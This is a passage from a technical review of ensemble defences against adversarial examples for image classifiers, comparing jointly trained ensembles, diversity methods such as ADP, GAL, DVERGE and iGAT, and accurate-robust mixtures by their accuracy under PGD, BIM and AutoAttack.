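| Clean, end | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| BIM, 5 steps, end | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| PGD, 5 steps, end | 15% | 44% | 44% |
| PGD, 20 steps, end | 1% | 30% | 43% |
| Transferred perturbations, end | 27% | 22% | 80% |
| Clean, best | 95% | 95% | 84% |
| BIM, 5 steps, best | 57% | 65% | 57% |
| PGD, 20 steps, best | 9% | 38% | 45% |
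| BIM, 500 steps, best | 16% | 13% | 46% |
| PGD, 500 steps, best | 4% | 2% | 44% |

The pair leads the adversarially trained network by four percentage points under five BIM steps, ties with it under five PGD steps and trails it by 13 points under 20 PGD steps. After 500 PGD steps, the pair labels 2% of the images correctly, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained network and 4% for a single undefended network. At this budget, averaging two networks slowed the attack but did not make the classifier more robust.

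Choosing the saved networks by their score under a weak attack favours the undefended models. Grefenstette and colleagues saw such models become more resistant to short attacks partway through training and then lose that resistance. The results in the "best" rows are from near this peak, where even a single undefended network matches the adversarially trained one under five BIM steps, though the longer attacks still defeat the undefended models.

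Transferred perturbations reduced the undefended pair's accuracy to 22%, while 20 PGD steps computed from the pair's own gradients left it at 30%. The 20-step attack had therefore clearly not converged, and seeing this did not require a longer attack. For the adversarially trained network, the 20-step attack using its own gradients was the stronger one, as is normal, reducing accuracy to 43% compared with 80% on transferred perturbations.

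At the end of training, the pair still led by 12 points on clean images. None of this lead came from averaging, since one undefended network was as accurate as the pair and the ensemble of four scored only 91%. In 2017, averaging accounted for more than half of the ensemble's lead. The Wide ResNets may have had less random variation for averaging to remove.

### Training an ensemble as one model

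An adversarially trained ensemble learns from perturbations that target its average prediction. If p̄(x) is the average probability that the members give to the true class of image x, training minimises the average of

−log p̄(x) − ρ·log p̄(x′)

where x′ is the perturbed image and ρ is the weight on the adversarial loss, which Grefenstette and colleagues set to 1. For each batch, they run seven attack steps on the ensemble's loss, starting from the clean images plus a little random noise. They then update the weights of all the members together, using the loss of the averaged prediction on both the clean and the perturbed images.

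Training the networks separately and averaging them afterwards differs from joint training in two ways. Each network is trained only on perturbations made against itself, and each has to label every image correctly on its own. Joint training lets a member fail on images that the others already classify correctly, because each member's gradient is multiplied by its share of the members' total probability for the true class, as it is in an attack on the ensemble's own loss. Suppose three of four members give the true class a probability of 0.97 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The fourth member's gradient is multiplied by 0.01/2.92, or about 1/300, so it learns almost nothing from that image. It would receive the full gradient if it were trained alone.

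Grefenstette and colleagues used two controls to separate the effect of joint training from that of size. One was a single adversarially trained network with layers one and a half times as wide. The other was a pair of adversarially trained networks whose predictions they averaged only at test time.

| Adversarially trained system | Clean, end | Clean, best | BIM, 500 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
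| One network | 82% | 84% | 46% | 44% |
| One wider network | 83% | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | Not reported | Not reported | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained as one model | 85% | 87% | 55% | 52% |

Widening the network and averaging two separately trained networks each added three points of accuracy under PGD. Training the two networks jointly added another five. With 10,000 test images, a five-point gap is too large to come from the choice of images, though Grefenstette and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The jointly trained pair was also about two points more accurate than the wider network on clean images.

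The size control slightly favors the single network. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so the wider network has about 2.25 times as many weights as the base network, while the pair has twice as many. The wider network and the pair each need about twice the base network's computation per prediction. Joint training takes about as much computation as training the two networks separately, because each attack step requires one pass through each network in either case. But in joint training the networks must exchange outputs at every step, so they cannot train independently on different machines.

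These results support the 2017 finding that adversarial training helps an ensemble. In that earlier experiment, bagging plus adversarial training gave 83.20% clean accuracy but was tested against only eight BIM steps. The adversarially trained ensembles still lost clean accuracy, though less than a single network did. The jointly trained pair recovered three of the 12 percentage points that one network lost, and four jointly trained networks recovered five, reaching 87% at the end of training.

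Going from two networks to four added little robustness. Against a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy at the end of training rose from 52% to 53%, and with the saved networks it was 52% for both ensemble sizes. An ensemble of ten might do better, but going from one network to two evidently helped much more than going from two to four.

#### The members on their own

Grefenstette and colleagues attacked each member of the four-network ensemble separately. They used the same logit-based loss they had used against the whole ensemble, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

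| Classifier | Clean | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble, averaging probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble, averaging logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

The members average 65.3% accuracy on clean images, 22 points below the ensemble. In the bagged ensemble of 2017, this gap was only 6.0 points. The worst member misclassifies half of the clean images, although a network of the same design reaches more than 80% accuracy when trained alone. This is probably because the update rule does little to train a member on images that the others already label correctly.

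The ensemble is still almost six points more robust than its best member. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members are more confident on the images where they are robust, so their correct answers outweigh the others' mistakes in the average, but they did not test this. Such an ensemble is closer to one network with four branches than to four interchangeable classifiers, and removing a member to save computation could make it much less robust.

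The last row tests for gradient masking by averaging logits, which avoids the flat gradients of very confident members. This lowered accuracy under attack by only one point, and clean accuracy also fell by 1.2 points. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore doubt that the ensemble's true robust accuracy is much below 48.7%. They do not report the strongest attack for the jointly trained pair, so its 52% under PGD may be a looser upper bound than the 49.7% for four networks.

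### Ensembles trained to fail differently

Joint adversarial training makes members differ as a side effect. Other methods deliberately make them differ, which is intended to stop a perturbation that fools one member from fooling the rest. *Learning from Peers* (2025) divides these methods into those that diversify the members' outputs and those that reduce the transfer of perturbations between members.

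#### Different wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains ensemble members to differ in the probabilities they give the wrong classes. It leaves out the true class's probability so that members can differ while still predicting the right class. ADP scales each member's vector of wrong-class probabilities to length one and rewards a large volume spanned by these vectors, which is greatest when they are perpendicular. With three networks and ten classes, an ideal solution divides the nine wrong classes into three groups, and each network spreads the probability it doesn't give the true class over a different group.

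The reward for volume on its own has no effect at the optimum, because the ordinary loss drives the probabilities of all wrong classes to zero. ADP therefore adds a second reward, for entropy in the average prediction, which keeps some probability on the wrong classes.

ADP raised the error rates of individual ResNet-20 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but lowered the error rate of an ensemble of three from 6.78% to 6.56%. It also raised the ensemble's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%. If that gain had been real, ADP would have made the ensemble more robust without reducing its clean accuracy.

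*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that the ADP ensemble seemed more robust than an adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02. However, the paper compares ADP's 30.4% under PGD with the adversarially trained model's 27.8% under BIM. ADP led under BIM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, but trailed under PGD, by 30.4% to 32.8%. A stronger reason is that the attacks took only ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget, which left no spare steps, as in the 2017 attack.

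The researchers then attacked the published ADP ensemble again at a budget of 0.01, changing the attack in stages.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of one-tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The boundary attack, repeated | 0% |

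Lengthening the PGD steps, with no other change, removed almost half of the apparent robustness. Using more than 250 steps did not strengthen the attack further, so PGD had converged at 10%, but the true robustness was zero. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it, so it can succeed where gradients near the original image are misleading. The perturbation budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255.

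#### Gradients in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, try to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b))

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and the gradients are with respect to the image. The expression is a smooth version of the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, which gives a similarity of −1, but the average pairwise similarity among five gradients cannot fall below −0.25.

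Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data and the network design but not the weights. With five ResNet-20 networks and a perturbation budget of 0.03, GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging of these attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations made for other networks, did better than GAL on both measures, with 66.5% accuracy under attack and 87.9% clean accuracy.

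The TRS method (transferability reduced smooth) also penalises similar gradients, and it keeps the gradients small so that the members' outputs change more smoothly. This addresses a gap in GAL, whose members' gradients can differ at the clean image but align again a short distance away, where an iterative attack computes its next steps.

#### Different fragile features

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that giving ensemble members different outputs or gradients had not made their weaknesses differ much in practice. Their method targets the fragile features directly. It takes two training images, such as a truck and a frog, and changes the frog slightly until one member's internal features for it resemble those for the truck. The changed image still looks like a frog, but that member tends to classify it as a truck. The method then trains the other members to label it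 as a frog. It repeats this process for each member, so all of them learn to ignore the features that fool the others.

DVERGE differs from adversarial training because a member never has to resist perturbations made against itself. It can satisfy the objective by relying on fragile features that the other members do not use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage because those features help clean accuracy. They report that DVERGE nearly eliminates transfer between members and makes the ensemble more robust to transfer attacks without much loss of clean accuracy. For robustness against an attacker who has the weights, they recommend combining DVERGE with adversarial training.

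#### Why difference alone is not enough

The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has 900 faint features, shows why blocking transfer between members does not protect the ensemble. Suppose ten members each use a separate set of 90 of these features, and the ensemble averages their scores. The members' gradients are then perpendicular, and perturbing one member's features does not affect the others.

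| Attack with a budget of 0.2 | One member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 99.87% |
| On one member's 90 features | 17.1% for the target, 82.9% for the others | 99.2% |
| On all 900 features | 17.1% | 0.13% |

The ensemble looks almost perfectly robust when an attack targets one member, but an attacker who targets all ten defeats it almost every time. The per-pixel budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing one member's features leaves the same budget for the other nine members' features. Real members share some features and use overlapping pixels, which can make a joint attack harder to compute, but perpendicular gradients don't guarantee robustness to one.

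#### Later scores under one attack

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, compared all four methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20 networks. They reported one set of results using the average of the members' probabilities and another using the highest probability that any member gave to each class.

| Method | Clean, average | PGD, 20 steps, average | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, highest |
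|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.15% | 12.32% | 9.10% | 7.66% |
| GAL | 80.85% | 41.72% | 36.76% | 9.26% |
| ADP | 82.14% | 39.63% | 35.53% | 27.72% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 41.39% | 39.20% | 35.15% |

These figures are consistent with ADP's fall to zero at a much smaller budget. In the original study, an ADP ensemble of three was 93.4% accurate on clean images, 11 points higher than the ensemble of eight here. Such a large difference suggests that Deng and Mu used versions trained partly on perturbed images, although they do not describe that training. The table is therefore poor evidence of what diversity contributes without adversarial training.

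The last column shows that GAL's accuracy fell from 36.76% to 9.26% when the members' predictions were combined by taking the highest probability instead of the average. Under that rule, a single member that the attack has made confidently wrong can determine the ensemble's prediction.

### Combining weak defences

A related idea is to combine several different defences, each of which stops some attacks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew how they worked. The attack succeeded against every combination, so they judged each one by how much it increased the average Euclidean length of the perturbation the attack needed.

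Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. On MNIST, an attack needed perturbations of length 4.76 to fool the combination, compared with 3.86 for reducing the colour levels alone and 1.38 for no defence. On CIFAR-10, it needed 0.60 for the combination, less than the 0.95 for reducing the colour levels alone. The two CIFAR-10 figures measure slightly different tasks, because the combination also had to detect the attack, but smoothing clearly added little.

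The second combination was an ensemble of classifiers for different groups of classes, plus one general classifier for all ten. It accepted an answer with full confidence only if every relevant classifier agreed. The attack by He and colleagues found perturbations that made all of them agree on a wrong digit. These perturbations were 81% larger than those needed to fool a single ordinary MNIST network, but still small.

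For the third, they combined three detectors of adversarial images that other researchers had designed independently, and rejected an image if any detector objected. The perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Perturbations made to evade one detector often evaded another, but this depended strongly on which detector they were made for. Those made for either of two detectors evaded the third detector more than 90% of the time, while those made for the third evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. An attacker who targets the detector that is hardest to evade may therefore come close to evading the others as well.

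Two later ensembles failed in the same way when *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested them on CIFAR-10. In the first, each network learns a different random division of the classes into two groups, and the ensemble chooses the class whose pattern of groups best matches the outputs. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at 0.5, which shows that their attack was ineffective. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

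The attack was flawed because it took logarithms of the outputs twice, which made the gradients unstable. Removing the logarithms and using a loss based on logits reduced accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and internal values at different numerical precisions. A hundred PGD steps reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, even though the attack used a simple loss on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which does not match the voting rule.

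### A theorem about two networks

All these failures involve weak components, whereas the jointly trained ensembles of Grefenstette and colleagues retained about half of their accuracy under long attacks. Deng and Mu offer a theoretical reason why an ensemble of defended networks might do better than a single defended network. Their theorem concerns "ambiguous pairs", pairs of training examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. Defended networks struggle with these pairs because their outputs change slowly between nearby inputs.

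The theorem assumes that a network that labels one example of a pair correctly tends to make a mild mistake on the other. More precisely, with a probability of at least 42.5%, it gives the first example's correct class a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J on that example and at most 0.5 + 1/J on the second example, for which that class is wrong. The constant J is greater than 2 and also helps determine how close the two examples must be. Under this and other conditions on the networks, combining two networks by averaging their scores or taking the highest score gives a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than using one network.

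The two-class case shows the reason for the threshold. When J = 5, the threshold is 0.7. A network that is right about an example gives the true class a probability of at least 0.7. A network that is wrong gives the wrong class at most 0.7, which leaves at least 0.3 for the true class. The average for the true class is therefore at least 0.5, so when the two networks disagree, their average tends to favor the one that is right. This resembles Grefenstette and colleagues' explanation for their four weak members.

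The theorem is limited, however. It covers two simple networks without convolutional layers and compares them with one network of the same design, rather than one with as many weights as the pair. It also measures error on a fixed set of examples, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses a perturbation after seeing both networks, which is how the undefended ensembles were defeated. Finally, much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that correct answers are more confident than mistakes, but a strong attack can produce very confident mistakes.

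Deng and Mu used the theorem to design an extra stage of training, iGAT. It attacks the whole ensemble with PGD and trains just one member on each perturbed image. The choice is random, but favours members that already give the true class a high probability. In an ensemble of eight, the member that does best on an image receives it about half the time. iGAT also penalises confident mistakes when the ensemble as a whole is wrong.

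iGAT raised the ADP ensemble's clean accuracy from 82.14% to 84.96% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.53% to 40.36%. DVERGE gained only 0.4 and 0.3 points. When images were sent instead to the members that were worst at them, ADP's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 46.25% to 41.31%, and sending them at random gave 42.60%. Specialisation therefore helped, as it seems to have done in joint adversarial training.

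None of these ensembles is as robust as a good single network. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Wang, Ye and colleagues scored 46.74% under AutoAttack, six points more than ADP with iGAT, and was two points less accurate on clean images. The comparison shows that making small networks differ does not replace adversarially training a larger one, but it does not show that ensembles use their weights inefficiently, because the ResNet-18 has several times as many weights as eight ResNet-20 networks together. The best single networks on CIFAR-10 now exceed 73% robust accuracy.

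### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

An ensemble can also combine one undefended network, for clean accuracy, with one adversarially trained network, for robustness. Bai and colleagues have developed this idea in two methods, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS. In its simplest form, the mixture gives each class the probability

(1 − α)·g + α·h

where g is the undefended network's probability, h is the robust network's, and α is the weight on the robust network.

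An attacker may be able to make the undefended network give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network prefers the true class to every other by a margin m that satisfies

α·m > 1 − α, or m > (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a margin of more than 0.25. With equal weights it would need a margin above 1, which is impossible, so averaging an undefended network with a robust one does not guarantee robustness.

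The following cases use α = 0.8. The first is a clean image that the robust network misclassifies, and in the other two an attacker has completely fooled the undefended network.

| Case | True class: undefended, robust | Main wrong class: undefended, robust | Mixture: true, wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99, 0.40 | 0.01, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.40 | Correct |
| Attack, wide margin | 0, 0.70 | 1, 0.20 | 0.56, 0.36 | Correct |
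| Attack, narrow margin | 0, 0.50 | 1, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.44 | Wrong |

The method works well only if the robust network has low confidence when it misclassifies clean images and high confidence when it classifies attacked images correctly. The undefended network can then correct the mistakes on clean images without overturning the correct answers under attack. If the robust network is equally confident in both situations, any gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of robustness.

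A mixture has to store both networks and run both for every prediction. If the networks are the same size, this takes twice the computation of a single network, compared with ten times for the 2017 ensemble. An attack on the mixture's loss may use most of its steps on the undefended network, which is easily fooled, and too few on the robust one, so an evaluator should also attack the robust network directly and keep the worst result for each image.

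### Comparing classifiers over a range of budgets

The experiments above use budgets from 0.01 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and most test each classifier at only one budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that single-budget tests can give a misleading ranking. A robust classifier can lose accuracy slowly as the budget grows, while another starts with higher accuracy but loses it faster, so their order depends on the budget. When they changed the budget from the usual one, all ten ImageNet classifiers in their test moved at least two places in the ranking.

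Their alternative searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label of each image. The accuracy under attack at ε is the share of images that need a perturbation larger than ε, so one set of attacks gives the accuracy at every ε. They combine several attacks, keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, and choose how to divide a fixed total number of steps among the attacks. Under the per-pixel rule, this matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of 13 classifiers. Like any attack, it gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

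A curve of accuracy against ε is useful for comparing an undefended ensemble with an adversarially trained network because their order changes. In the experiment of Grefenstette and colleagues, the undefended pair led by 12 points at ε = 0 and trailed by about 42 points at 8/255, so the curves must cross between those budgets. The ADP result suggests that they can cross at a very small budget. That ensemble fell from 93.4% to zero at a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, whereas a network that keeps roughly 44% accuracy at 8/255 must keep at least as much at any smaller budget. The larger bagged ensemble of 2017 may stay accurate at larger budgets, but its accuracy would have to remain high up to 0.02 to preserve the published ranking under BIM.
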